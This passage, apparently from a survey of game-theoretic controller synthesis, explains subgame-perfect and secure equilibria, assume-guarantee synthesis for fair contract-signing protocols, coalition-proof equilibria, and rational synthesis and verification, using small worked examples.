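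In their model, agents care first about reaching their own goals and only then about costs, so no tax can make an agent give up a goal that it could achieve. The solar houses have similar priorities because an unfinished task has infinite cost, so a tax can make a house move its washing to another quarter-hour but not skip it.

If players care only about their payoffs, a designer can make any combination of actions stable by changing those payoffs. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that two payoff levels are enough if the game need not be zero-sum. The designer gives each player the higher payoff for the prescribed action and the lower payoff for every other action, so following the prescription is best whatever the others do. Their algorithm looks for the smallest total change to the payoffs that makes the prescribed actions stable. They point out that an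 attacker who can alter payoffs could use the same method to steer the players. So if a schedule is stable under penalties, that is no evidence that it is good or that the players would have agreed to it.

In the two-house example, a well-chosen penalty produces the best schedule for the group. If house 1 must pay an extra 2 to use slot 1, its bill rises from 0 to 2 when house 2 also uses slot 1, while slot 2 would cost it only 1. House 2 still prefers slot 1 whatever house 1 does. The import-free schedule is then the only equilibrium, and nobody pays the penalty. The right amount depends on how much each house would gain by leaving the desired schedule. The study instead bases its penalty on the bill each house can guarantee for itself, which is 0 for house 1.

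However, house 1 might refuse to take part, because it pays 1 with the penalty but on its own could run its task from its own panels for free. House 2 goes from paying 2 to earning 1. If house 2 paid house 1 a reward of 2 for using slot 2, house 1 would earn 1 and house 2 would pay 1, so both would be better off than in the equilibrium without incentives. *Game Theoretic Methods for the Smart Grid* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2012) discusses side payments of this kind as part of cooperative game theory, which applies when players can communicate and make agreements.

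Other researchers have tried to design the ordinary payoffs so that the equilibrium is already a good schedule. In *Selfish Energy Sharing in Prosumer Communities* (2019), households with batteries benefit most when their combined demand matches the forecast supply. The algorithm lets households replace their schedules with better ones until no household can improve its own. Saad and colleagues warn that this procedure, called best-response dynamics, converges only for certain payoff functions and may settle on an inefficient equilibrium. In the two-house example, it would start from the import-free schedule, move house 1 to slot 1 and stop. *Sharing Energy in Wide Area* (2024) proves that, under a stated assumption, its energy-sharing game has exactly one equilibrium, which is also the only optimal solution of an ordinary optimisation problem. The participants then don't have to agree on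 which equilibrium to use.

Even a correctly set penalty applies only to departures from the schedule. The global controller relies on the task lists that the houses submit, so house 1 could falsely declare that its task has to run in slot 1. The controller would then have to give it that slot, and the group would import one unit with no deviation to penalise. Saad and colleagues identify cheating as a problem for game-theoretic designs, as well as participants choosing unintended actions because of a failure or a delay in learning. If a faulty timer starts house 1's machine in the wrong slot, the group still imports the extra unit, and the penalty only adds to house 1's bill.

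## Equilibria with credible threats and protection from harm

In the solar study, a global controller charges the penalties. Without such an authority, only the players' own threats keep them to an agreement, and a Nash equilibrium may depend on a threat that nobody would carry out, such as Refuse in the two-step example's equilibrium (Stop, Refuse). Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. A Nash equilibrium also leaves players free to harm each other when they can do so without lowering their own payoffs, which secure equilibrium rules out.

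### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

Brice gives the example of a car park whose only entrance is too narrow for two cars to pass. The drivers need a rule about who goes first, and a way to deter anyone from breaking it. Suppose that if one car jumps the queue, all the others stop forever. This threat makes the rule a Nash equilibrium, but the other drivers are unlikely to carry it out because they want to get home too.

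Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter definition in 1965. A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, the players' strategies from that point on form a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, called a subgame. This includes histories that occur only if one or more players depart from their strategies.

In the two-step example, if player 1 chooses Go, player 2 gets 1 from Help and 0 from Refuse, so only Help is an equilibrium of the remaining game. Given that player 2 would choose Help, player 1 gets 1 from Go and 0 from Stop. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore (Go, Help).

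Brihaye and colleagues connect the definition to software bugs, because the players keep acting rationally even after a bug has taken the system off its planned course. Acting rationally afterwards doesn't undo the damage. For example, if a bug makes player 2 refuse, both players still end up with 0.

### The negotiation function

The calculation above worked backwards from the last move. A play on a graph with cycles may have no last move, so an algorithm needs another starting point. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021) introduced the negotiation function for this purpose. The function operates on labels. The label λ(*v*) of a vertex *v* is the lowest payoff that the owner of *v* will accept from there on. A play is consistent with the labels if, at every vertex on it, the owner gets at least the label from the rest of the play.

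1. At first every label is −∞, so nobody demands anything.
2. For each vertex, compute the highest payoff its owner can secure against all the other players. They try to keep this payoff low, but after every history their plan must lead to a play that is consistent with the current labels, assuming that the owner goes along with it from then on.
3. Use these payoffs as the new labels, and repeat step 2 until no label changes.

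Labels can only rise, because each new requirement rules out some of the threats the other players could make. For parity and mean-payoff games, the plays consistent with the final labels are exactly the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria.

In the two-step example, the labels change as follows. The table leaves out the end states, where nobody has a choice.

| Round | Label for player 1 at the start | Label for player 2 after Go | Consistent plays |
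|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −∞ | all three |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Stop; Go, then Help |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Go, then Help |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Go, then Help |

In round 1, player 2 can secure 1 after Go by helping. Player 1 can secure only 0, because player 2 may still threaten to refuse. These values are the players' labels. They equal the values of the coalition games, and the plays consistent with them are the outcomes of Nash equilibria. In round 2, player 2 can no longer plan to refuse, because refusing would give it less than its label of 1. Player 1 can therefore demand 1, which rules out Stop. Round 3 leaves the labels unchanged.

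Step 2 is a two-player zero-sum game between Prover, who represents the coalition, and Challenger, who represents the owner of the vertex. Prover proposes a consistent play. Challenger either accepts it or departs from it at one of the owner's vertices, and Prover must then propose a consistent play from the new position. In the game for player 1's label in round 2, Prover might propose Stop, which is consistent with the labels of round 1. Challenger departs by choosing Go. The only consistent play from there goes through Help, so Challenger accepts and gets 1.

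Brihaye and colleagues had used an early form of this method for games in which each player wants to reach a target in as few steps as possible. They labeled each vertex with the number of steps within which the player who owns it must reach their target. Such games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Brihaye and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists with payoffs between given bounds (the constrained existence problem) is PSPACE-complete.

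### When the labels rule out every play

Parity games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but mean-payoff games may have none. In the standard example, player 1 moves at vertex A and player 2 at vertex B. Each can pass the token to the other or leave the game for good. With suitable edge weights, the long-run average payoffs are as follows.

| How the play continues | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
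|---|---|---|
| player 1 leaves from A | 1 | 1 |
| player 2 leaves from B | 2 | 2 |
| nobody ever leaves | 0 | 3 |

The labels rise until nothing satisfies them:

| Round | Label for player 1 at A | Label for player 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | ∞ | ∞ |

In round 1, each player can guarantee itself the payoff it gets by leaving. If both insist on at least these payoffs, a play from B is acceptable only if player 2 eventually leaves, so player 1 can pass the token and demand 2. But then player 1 will never leave for 1, so player 2 can keep returning the token and demand 3. No play from A or B gives player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 3, so there is no subgame-perfect equilibrium from either vertex.

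The game does have a Nash equilibrium in which player 2 leaves at its first turn because player 1 threatens to leave if the token comes back. This threat is not credible because, if the token did come back, player 1 would do better to return it to B, where player 2 plans to leave and give both players a payoff of 2.

Step 2 may also repeat forever. In another of Brice's mean-payoff games, two of the labels are 1 after the first round, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2 without reaching it. The algorithm for mean-payoff games therefore guesses the final labels, checks that another round would not raise them, and looks for a consistent play with the required payoffs. Brice proves that the final labels can be written in polynomial space, which places the problem in NP.

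Constrained existence for subgame-perfect equilibria is NP-complete in parity and mean-payoff games, as it is for Nash equilibria, so excluding empty threats does not raise the problem's complexity class. For parity games, the best earlier algorithm took exponential time, and for mean-payoff games nobody had known whether the problem was decidable. In energy games it is undecidable.

### Harm that costs nothing

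In the variant with Exploit, player 2 gets a payoff of 1 from either Help or Exploit, so the game has three subgame-perfect equilibria: (Go, Help), (Go, Exploit) and (Stop, Exploit). An engineer can obtain (Go, Help) by requiring both players to succeed, but player 2 could then switch to Exploit without lowering its own payoff, which would reduce player 1's payoff from 1 to 0.

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Marcin Jurdziński proposed secure equilibria for such cases. Each player first tries to maximise its own payoff and, among strategies that give it the same payoff, prefers those that give the other player less. A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for players with these preferences, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, or harm the other without harming itself.

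The game with Exploit has six strategy profiles.

| Profile | Payoffs | Secure? |
|---|---|---|
| (Go, Help) | (1, 1) | no: player 2 can switch to Exploit, which harms only player 1 |
| (Go, Exploit) | (0, 1) | no: player 1 can switch to Stop, which harms only player 2 |
| (Go, Refuse) | (0, 0) | no: player 2 gains by helping |
| (Stop, Help) | (0, 0) | no: player 1 gains by going |
| (Stop, Refuse) | (0, 0) | yes |
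| (Stop, Exploit) | (0, 0) | yes |

In every secure equilibrium, player 1 stops and both players get 0, one unit less than each would get from (Go, Help). Player 1 is safe only because its payoff is already as low as it can be. If it cares only about its own payoff, it might as well choose Go, which gives it 0 at worst and 1 if player 2 helps. It would have a real reason to stop if Stop gave it a positive payoff, say ½, which it would lose if it chose Go and player 2 chose Exploit.

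The loss disappears if Exploit gives player 2 even slightly less than Help does. Suppose Exploit gives player 2 a payoff of 0.9, perhaps because cheating damages its reputation. Switching from Help to Exploit now lowers player 2's payoff by 0.1, so (Go, Help) is secure. When a synthesis tool finds no secure equilibrium with the required payoffs, an engineer can therefore look for a move that harms another player without lowering the payoff of the player who makes it, and try to add a penalty for that move.

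A secure equilibrium may not be subgame perfect. (Stop, Refuse) is secure with or without Exploit, even though it depends on player 2's empty threat to refuse. The assumption about motives in a secure equilibrium is more pessimistic than in a Nash equilibrium but less pessimistic than in a zero-sum game, where player 2 would give up its own payoff to make player 1 fail.

### Assume-guarantee synthesis

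Chatterjee and Henzinger built a synthesis method on the same idea. Its input is a set of processes, each with an objective and with every move it could possibly make. The method looks for a restriction of each process, which amounts to a program for it. For three processes P₁, P₂ and P₃ with objectives φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, the restricted versions P₁′, P₂′ and P₃′ must satisfy four conditions:

- P₁′ running with unrestricted P₂ and P₃ guarantees (φ₂ ∧ φ₃) → φ₁.
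- P₂′ running with unrestricted P₁ and P₃ guarantees (φ₁ ∧ φ₃) → φ₂.
- P₃′ running with unrestricted P₁ and P₂ guarantees (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) → φ₃.
- P₁′, P₂′ and P₃′ running together guarantee φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃.

The implications mean that, whatever moves two of the processes make, if both reach their objectives, the third does too. On their own, the implications would allow a controller to meet its specification by making the other side fail, which is what Brenguier and colleagues criticise in winning under hypothesis. The last condition rules this out by requiring all the objectives to hold when all the processes follow their programs.

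With two players, the two-step example has the solution (Go, Help). If player 1 goes, player 2 can reach its goal only by helping, so player 1 reaches its goal as well. If player 2 plans Help, player 1 can reach its goal only if player 2 does too. Once Exploit is available, there is no solution. Go fails because player 2 can succeed while player 1 fails, and Stop fails because neither player succeeds.

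### Signing a contract online

*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (Chatterjee and Raman, 2010) applies the method to a problem in which the main danger is that one party can harm the other without losing anything itself. Two parties want to exchange signatures over a network, but neither wants to sign first because the other may never sign in return. A trusted third party could collect both signatures and then distribute them, but it would have to take part in every exchange, so most practical protocols call on it only when something goes wrong.

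The players are the originator, who proposes the contract, the recipient, who is asked to sign it, and the third party. In the normal exchange, the originator announces that it wants to sign, the recipient replies that it is willing, the originator sends its signature, and the recipient sends its own. The originator can also ask the third party to abort, and either signer can ask it to resolve the exchange by issuing a substitute for the missing signature. Messages between the two signers may get lost, but messages to and from the third party always arrive eventually.

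Chatterjee and Raman wrote the objectives in temporal logic. In outline,

- the originator must send the first message and then end up with the recipient's signature, or else with confirmation of an abort while the recipient never gets the originator's signature;
- the recipient must have the corresponding protection once it has received a proposal;
- the third party must answer requests and treat both signers alike, so that both get substitute signatures or both get confirmation of an abort, but never a mixture.

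Together these objectives imply fairness: if one signer obtains proof of the other's commitment, the other eventually obtains proof too.

Treating the other players as adversaries fails here. The recipient can't guarantee its objective if the third party may side with the originator, for example by giving the originator a substitute signature and then aborting the exchange. Assuming that everyone cooperates is too permissive, because it allows a protocol in which each signer asks the third party separately for the other's signature. If the recipient asks straight after the first message, it gets the originator's signature. The originator then can't get the recipient's signature, because its request would have to include the recipient's reply, which the recipient never sent.

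Chatterjee and Raman define an attack as behaviour by some of the participants that meets all their own objectives but violates the objective of someone who follows the protocol. They prove that no solution of assume-guarantee synthesis for this problem allows an attack. The proof relies on the fact that, in contract signing, neither signer can make a correctly restricted third party fail. In problems without this property, one process could make both of the others fail without violating any of the three implications, since each would have a failed objective on its left side.

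They also prove that the third party is necessary. Without it, the recipient can stop as soon as it has the originator's signature, which satisfies the recipient and harms the originator. Cryptographers already knew that fair exchange is impossible without a third party, and this argument gives a game-theoretic proof.

#### Three known protocols

The three protocols that Chatterjee and Raman compared share the same four-message exchange. They differ in how the third party responds to requests.

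| Protocol | Third party's response | A solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer–Markowitch | sends its decision to both signers and ignores later requests | yes |
| Asokan–Shoup–Waidner | answers only the signer who asked | no |
| Garay–Jakobsson–MacKenzie | answers only the signer who asked | no |

Researchers had already found weaknesses in the Asokan–Shoup–Waidner protocol by hand. The recipient can ask for a substitute signature right after the first message. When the originator then tries to abort, the third party tells it to resolve the exchange instead, which it can't do without the recipient's reply. The originator can also cheat by obtaining a substitute signature and then aborting, which leaves the recipient with nothing.

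The Garay–Jakobsson–MacKenzie protocol fails for a less serious reason. It is fair to both signers, and it fails only because the chosen objective requires the third party to treat them alike. Suppose the recipient receives the originator's signature and goes silent. The originator asks the third party for a substitute signature and gets one, so both signers have what they need. The objective now requires the third party to send the recipient a substitute too, but the protocol allows this only on request, and the recipient has no reason to ask. Chatterjee and Raman note that one could use a weaker objective.

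The analysis also shows that the solutions need few restrictions. The third party must send its first decision to both signers and never contradict it. The originator may not abort before sending the first message, send its signature after asking to abort, or ask to abort after sending its signature. Neither the originator nor the third party may stay idle indefinitely. The recipient needs no restrictions. The Kremer–Markowitch protocol satisfies all these rules, so an algorithm could have produced it.

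#### A protocol that lets the recipient withdraw

In all three protocols, only the originator can ask for an abort. A recipient that agrees to sign and then changes its mind cannot withdraw, because the originator can obtain a substitute signature and hold it to the contract. Chatterjee and Raman used the solutions from their prototype to design a more symmetric protocol. When the recipient asks to abort, the third party first asks the originator whether it wants to complete the exchange. If the originator says yes in time, both get substitute signatures. Otherwise, both get confirmation of an abort.

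This protocol needs stronger assumptions. Messages to and from the third party must arrive within a known time. Otherwise, if the recipient asks to abort while the originator's signature is on its way, the originator's answer may reach the third party too late. The third party then aborts, and the recipient may receive the signature while the originator has only a confirmation of the abort. The proof also requires the third party to follow its program exactly, so the proof covers attacks by the two signers but not by the third party. The protocol is the researchers' own extension of the synthesised solutions, and it doesn't satisfy all four conditions of assume-guarantee synthesis.

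For objectives of this kind, the solutions are secure equilibria of a three-player game, and an algorithm can compute them in time quadratic in the size of the model. The models are small because they treat each message as a single unit. The method therefore finds attacks that use an unexpected order of messages, but it can't find weaknesses in the encryption or signatures.

### Coalitions

Some systems need protection from groups of cheats as well as single ones, and may have no trusted third party. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) introduces strong secure equilibria for this purpose. In these equilibria, if a coalition changes its strategies in a way that hurts an outsider, at least one of its members also ends up worse off. The name comes from Robert Aumann's strong equilibria, in which no coalition can gain by changing its members'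 strategies together.

In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each have an endless supply of items to exchange with the other two. Alice cheats Bob if she eventually stops sending him items and has received at least one more from him than she sent. When two of them trade directly, either can cheat the other. They can instead trade through the third person, but that person might help one of them cheat the other.

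Under the proposed rule, anyone who has been cheated stops trading with everyone involved. If Charlie helps Alice cheat Bob, Bob stops sending items to both. Alice is satisfied because she is ahead, but Charlie has lost his trade with Bob without cheating anyone himself, so he has no reason to help. Each of the three can then act as the intermediary for the other two, although none of them is trustworthy.

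The argument assumes that trade never ends. If Charlie knew that an exchange was the last, he would have no future trade with Bob to lose. The argument also assumes that Alice can't compensate Charlie. If she could share her gain with him, the coalition might harm Bob without leaving either member worse off. An engineer would have to include such payments in the model to find out whether the protocol still works when agents can make them.

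An algorithm that checks for strong secure equilibria again uses a game between Prover and Challenger. At each step, Prover proposes a move, and Challenger accepts it or chooses a different one. If Challenger chooses a different move, the player who owns the current vertex joins a list of deviators. Suppose Prover wants a play in which everyone succeeds. Challenger wins if someone fails while all the deviators succeed, because the deviators would then form a coalition that can harm another player without loss to its own members. Challenger also wins if it accepts every move and some player still fails.

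The list of deviators makes the problem harder than for subgame-perfect equilibria, since even ten players have 1,024 possible lists. Brice shows that constrained existence for strong secure equilibria is PSPACE-complete in parity games. If a separate automaton describes each player's objective, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, but it is solvable in polynomial time when the number of players and the number of priorities are fixed. This case matters in practice because protocols often have few participants.

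This protection relies on potential attackers having something to lose. Brice and colleagues model the communication network as a player that nobody can harm, so it can join any coalition without risk. An engineer can add an outside attacker in the same way. The protocol must then withstand everything these players might do, just as a winning strategy must withstand an adversary. It can rely on self-interest only for the participants who want the exchange to succeed.

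## Synthesis when the other agents are rational

Rational synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that has to meet its specification while the other agents pursue their own goals. A contract-signing protocol includes a program for every participant, but an engineer often builds the program for only one agent. A company that owns one dam, for example, can't install software in its competitors' dams.

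### Cooperative and non-cooperative versions

Let player 0 be the controller and players 1 to *n* the agents. The controller commits to a strategy σ₀, and the agents then choose theirs. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) models their choice as a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone while the controller keeps to σ₀. Whether the controller would gain by changing doesn't matter, because it is a program that runs as installed. The agents' strategies in such a profile are a rational response to σ₀.

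Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, introduced the cooperative version. Their algorithm returns a controller and a suggested strategy for each agent. The suggested strategies must be a rational response, and the resulting play must satisfy the controller's objective. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, consider this too optimistic for many systems, because the designer may have no way to communicate with the agents, and an agent may choose another strategy that is just as good for it. In their non-cooperative version, the algorithm returns only the controller σ₀, which must succeed against every rational response.

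In the definitions below, R means "σ₁, …, σₙ are a rational response to σ₀" and W means "the outcome satisfies the controller's objective".

| Problem | Condition |
|---|---|
| Classical synthesis | ∃σ₀ ∀σ₁, …, σₙ: W |
| Cooperative rational synthesis | ∃σ₀ ∃σ₁, …, σₙ: R and W |
| Non-cooperative rational synthesis | ∃σ₀ ∀σ₁, …, σₙ: if R, then W |

A winning strategy also solves the non-cooperative problem, because it succeeds against every response. A solution to the non-cooperative problem also solves the cooperative one if there is at least one rational response for the designer to suggest.

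In the two-step example, let player 1 be the controller and player 2 the only agent.

| Problem | Without Exploit | With Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | no solution: player 2 can refuse | no solution |
| Cooperative | Go, with Help as the suggestion | Go, with Help as the suggestion |
| Non-cooperative | Go: Help is the only rational response | no solution: Exploit is also a rational response to Go |

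Without Exploit, the example also has the Nash equilibrium (Stop, Refuse), but this is not a problem here because player 2 can only lose by refusing once the controller has committed to Go.

With Exploit, the two rational versions differ because player 2 is indifferent between Help and Exploit. Go would solve both versions if Exploit gave player 2 a payoff of 0.9, and neither version would have a solution if it gave 1.1. Ties are common when agents can only win or lose. Kupferman and colleagues note that an agent that can't reach its objective has no reason to follow any particular strategy, so they also consider agents that have several objectives and get a numerical reward that depends on which ones the play satisfies.

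### Committing to a threat

Fisman and colleagues illustrate the value of commitment with two agents in a file-sharing network. Each wants to download infinitely often, which it can do only while the other uploads, and neither gains anything by uploading. The agent we control has no winning strategy, because the other might never upload. But it can commit to tit for tat, uploading in the first step and then copying the other agent's previous action. The other agent can then download infinitely often only if it uploads infinitely often, so both agents achieve their goals in every rational response.

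With two agents outside the designer's control, the outcome can depend on which rational response the agents choose. In an example from Kupferman and colleagues, the controller decides who may download. Its specification allows an agent to download only if the other agent uploaded in the previous step, and requires both agents to upload infinitely often. The agents want to download infinitely often. Suppose the controller permits every download that the rule allows. The designer can suggest tit for tat to both agents, which solves the cooperative problem. But it is also rational for both agents never to upload, because an agent that starts uploading alone lets only the other agent download.

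Kupferman and colleagues conclude that the non-cooperative problem has no solution here, but their argument rules out only this one controller. Another controller works. It permits downloads after every step in which both agents upload. If one agent ever uploads alone, the controller lets that agent download in every later step and blocks the other forever. An agent that always uploads is therefore certain to reach its goal, so both agents must reach their goals in every rational response. They can both do so only if neither ever uploads alone and they upload together infinitely often, which is what the specification requires.

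The controller threatens to break its own download rule, but it never does so when the other agents respond rationally. This solution depends on the rule being part of the specification, as it is in the published formula. If the network physically couldn't deliver a file that nobody had uploaded, the threat would be impossible and Kupferman and colleagues' conclusion would be correct.

Fisman and colleagues compare rational synthesis to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested behaviour leads to a desired result. The controller in this example influences the agents through its own moves, whereas the penalties for the solar houses changed the agents' payoffs directly.

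### Agents that make only credible threats

A controller's commitment does not stop the agents from making empty threats to each other. Suppose we remove Exploit from the two-step example, treat both players as agents, and add a controller that has no moves and wants the play to go through Help. The agents can then respond rationally with the Nash equilibrium (Stop, Refuse), in which the controller fails. If the agents always respond with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats, only (Go, Help) remains and the controller succeeds.

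Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives*, solve this version through a game with three players:

- Prover 1 makes the controller's moves.
- Challenger proposes the agents' moves and predicts which players will reach their objectives. It is looking for a rational response that makes the controller fail.
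- Prover 2 may replace a proposed move with another one, to show that an agent would gain by deviating.

After an agent deviates, Challenger must make a new prediction in which that agent does not gain. Prover 1 sees where the token goes but not whether a move was Challenger's proposal or Prover 2's replacement, because otherwise it could adapt to information that the real controller does not have. The algorithm then merges the two provers into one player and removes the hidden information, which leaves an ordinary parity game.

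### How hard the problems are

If the objectives are LTL formulas, cooperative rational synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, like classical synthesis. It can't be easier, because classical synthesis is a special case. To see this, give a single agent the negation of the controller's formula φ₀ as its objective. A suggested strategy that lets the controller succeed is then rational only if the agent has no way to make the controller fail, so σ₀ must be a winning strategy. (The proof printed by Fisman and colleagues gives the agent an objective that is always true. This works for the non-cooperative version, but in the cooperative version such an agent would follow any suggestion.)

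The non-cooperative problem is also complete for doubly exponential time, but its definition has an extra layer of quantifiers. There must be a σ₀ such that, for all the agents' strategies, either the controller succeeds or *there is* an agent with a profitable deviation. Kupferman and colleagues translated the problem into a logic with quantifiers over strategies. According to Bruyère and colleagues, this method takes triply exponential time because it relies on the logic's general-purpose algorithm. Later work with tree automata achieved the doubly exponential bound.

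For simpler objectives on a given graph, the two versions differ more. A controller that succeeds has nothing to gain by changing its strategy, so with Nash responses the cooperative problem is the constrained existence problem with a lower bound of 1 on the controller's payoff. For parity objectives, the cooperative problem is in NP with Nash responses and NP-complete with subgame-perfect responses.

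The non-cooperative problem is harder. Condurache, Filiot and colleagues (2016), in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis*, analysed it for Nash responses, and Bruyère and colleagues for subgame-perfect ones. For parity objectives, the bounds are:

| Responses | Any number of players | Fixed number of players |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | exponential time; PSPACE-hard | polynomial space; NP-hard and coNP-hard |
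| Subgame-perfect | doubly exponential time; PSPACE-hard | exponential time; NP-hard and coNP-hard |

The running time is doubly exponential only in the number of players, and singly exponential in the size of the graph and the number of priorities. For reachability objectives and a fixed number of players, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for both kinds of response. This is useful in practice because a controller often deals with only a few other agents.

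### Agents that avoid dominated strategies

Nash equilibrium assumes that each agent's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. Assume-admissible synthesis instead assumes that the other agents play admissible strategies, meaning strategies that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one where the other fails, where a case is a choice of strategies by the other players. In the two-player definition from Brenguier and colleagues, the controller needs an admissible strategy that succeeds against every admissible strategy of the other player.

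In the two-step example without Exploit, Go dominates Stop because Go succeeds if player 2 helps and Stop never succeeds. Help dominates Refuse for the same reason. The admissible strategies are therefore Go and Help, and the controller succeeds. Stop is not a solution here, although it is one under the weaker rule that the controller must succeed whenever the other player does. With Exploit, player 2 has two admissible strategies, Help and Exploit, so the controller has no solution, as in non-cooperative rational synthesis.

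Neither assumption is stronger in general. In the game where the controller only watches, both agents avoid dominated strategies by choosing Go and Help, so the controller succeeds even though it fails against some Nash responses. A controller can also succeed against every pure Nash equilibrium but fail against agents that avoid dominated strategies. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and must each choose a side at the same moment. The controller's goal is for both to get through, which they do if they choose the same side. Every pure Nash equilibrium has them on the same side, because otherwise either robot could fix the problem by switching. But left and right are both admissible, since each works if the other robot makes the same choice, so two robots that merely avoid dominated strategies could block each other.

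Admissibility lets different companies compute the controllers for their components independently. Brenguier and colleagues show that if each player uses an admissible strategy that wins against all admissible strategies of the other, both players reach their objectives. Strategies from two different Nash equilibria, by contrast, may not work together.

Deciding whether the controller has such a strategy is PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives, which list the sets of vertices that the token may visit infinitely often. One can also eliminate dominated strategies repeatedly, because a strategy may become dominated once the other players have discarded some of theirs. Repeated elimination also assumes that the players expect each other to avoid dominated strategies.

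### One agent with several goals

A third approach treats the environment as a single agent with several goals that may conflict. After the controller commits to σ₀, the agent chooses a Pareto-optimal play, meaning that no other play it could bring about satisfies all the same goals and at least one more. In the non-cooperative version, the controller must succeed in every such play. The engineer must know the agent's goals but not how it ranks them.

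Suppose player 2 in the two-step example wants income, which both Help and Exploit provide, and a good reputation, which only Help provides. Then Help is the only Pareto-optimal response to Go, and the controller succeeds. But if Help provides only a good reputation and Exploit provides only income, both responses are Pareto optimal and the controller may fail.

This approach also assumes that all parts of the environment coordinate. If one company owned both agents in the file-sharing network, it would have them both upload, because they can then reach both goals. The simple controller, which permits every download that the rule allows, would be enough.

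*As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) studies agents that want to reach targets at low cost. It proves that the cooperative problem with Pareto-optimal responses is PSPACE-complete, and that the non-cooperative problem is NEXPTIME-complete if all the agent's goals use the same weights. NEXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

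The methods make different assumptions about what the agents know:

| Method | What the agents know or expect |
|---|---|
| Classical synthesis | no assumption |
| Cooperative rational synthesis | they know σ₀ and the suggested strategies, and expect each other to follow them |
| Non-cooperative rational synthesis | they know σ₀, and each correctly anticipates the others' strategies |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | each knows the game and its own objective, but doesn't have to predict anyone's strategy |
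| Pareto-optimal responses | a single agent knows σ₀ and coordinates all its parts |

Fisman and colleagues argue that the expectation in the cooperative version is reasonable for a published standard. A programmer who implements a standard usually assumes that the program will interact with others that follow it. If the standard is an equilibrium, the programmer has no reason to depart from it.

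### Checking a controller that already exists

Rational verification checks whether a finished controller meets its specification against every rational response. Brice gives the example of a self-driving car whose first priority is that nobody dies. If every other driver might be conspiring to kill the passenger, the car would do best to stay locked in a garage. A test against all possible behaviour would therefore reject any car that is useful on the road.

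To check a finite-state controller, Brice combines its memory states with the vertices of the game. This fixes the controller's moves, so only the agents have choices. The controller passes if this combined game has no equilibrium in which its payoff is at or below the required threshold. An algorithm for constrained existence can search for such an equilibrium, and any it finds is a counterexample.

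The same method can check a whole set of controllers. If the program leaves some decisions open, Brice adds a player called Demon to make them. Demon gets the same payoff whatever happens, so it may choose any controller in the set, and the test succeeds only if all of them are good.

Rational verification is coNP-complete for parity and mean-payoff games, with either Nash or subgame-perfect responses, and undecidable for energy games. In *Iterated Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces*, Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge (2017) ask whether a property holds in some or in every Nash equilibrium of a system, a related question in which the controller has no special role.

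#### When no rational response exists

A claim about every rational response is automatically true if no rational response exists. This can happen in mean-payoff games, which may lack a subgame-perfect equilibrium. One example is the earlier game in which two players pass a token back and forth, and the long-run payoffs are (1, 1) if player 1 leaves, (2, 2) if player 2 leaves and (0, 3) if nobody does. Suppose we add a controller that has no moves and always gets 0. By the definition, this controller still guarantees a payoff above 1, because the two players have no subgame-perfect response. Brice calls this problem the "temptation of chaos", since a controller can satisfy the definition by making it impossible for the agents to act rationally.

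The problem doesn't arise in parity games, because every strategy of the controller has a subgame-perfect response. With long-run average payoffs, a controller with unlimited memory can cause it even when there is only one agent. Suppose the agent decides how long to wait, and after it has waited *k* steps, the controller rewards it in *k* out of every *k* + 1 steps from then on. The agent gets nothing if it waits forever, but it can improve on any finite wait by waiting one step longer, so it has no best response. This example adapts one of Brice's by adding simple payoffs.

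*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) and *Perspective Multi-Player Games*, by Kupferman and Shenwald, avoid the problem by requiring that at least one rational response exist. But when no such response exists, this rejects the controller without considering how the agents might behave. Brice instead tests the controller against responses that are as rational as possible. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy, whatever the history so far. The method finds the smallest ε for which such a response exists and requires the controller to reach its threshold in every response that is an equilibrium for that ε.

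In the token game, the smallest ε is 1. If both players always plan to leave, player 1 gets 1 at its vertex but could get 2 by passing the token, a gain of 1. The controller still gets 0 in every such response, so it now correctly fails the test.

For mean-payoff games, Brice proves that the smallest ε is a number of polynomial length. An algorithm can find it by binary search, with an NP query at each step, and use one last query to look for a response in which the controller misses its threshold. Constructing a controller is harder. Nobody knows whether this problem, rational synthesis, is decidable for mean-payoff games with several agents, even if the controller must have finite memory.

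### If the agents are not rational

The main objection to all these methods is that their guarantee no longer holds if an agent acts irrationally, for example because of a bug, or if the engineer has misjudged its goal. With Nash responses, one agent's mistake may also give the others a reason to change their strategies.

The designer can instead rely on rationality for only part of the specification, by adding a second formula that the controller must satisfy in every environment. A dam controller could then guarantee that the valley never floods, whatever the other companies do, and rely on their self-interest only for its sales. This helps if the controller can prevent the most serious failures alone. But if Stop has a payoff of ½ and the engineer demands at least ½ in every environment, the controller can no longer choose Go and loses the benefit of cooperation.

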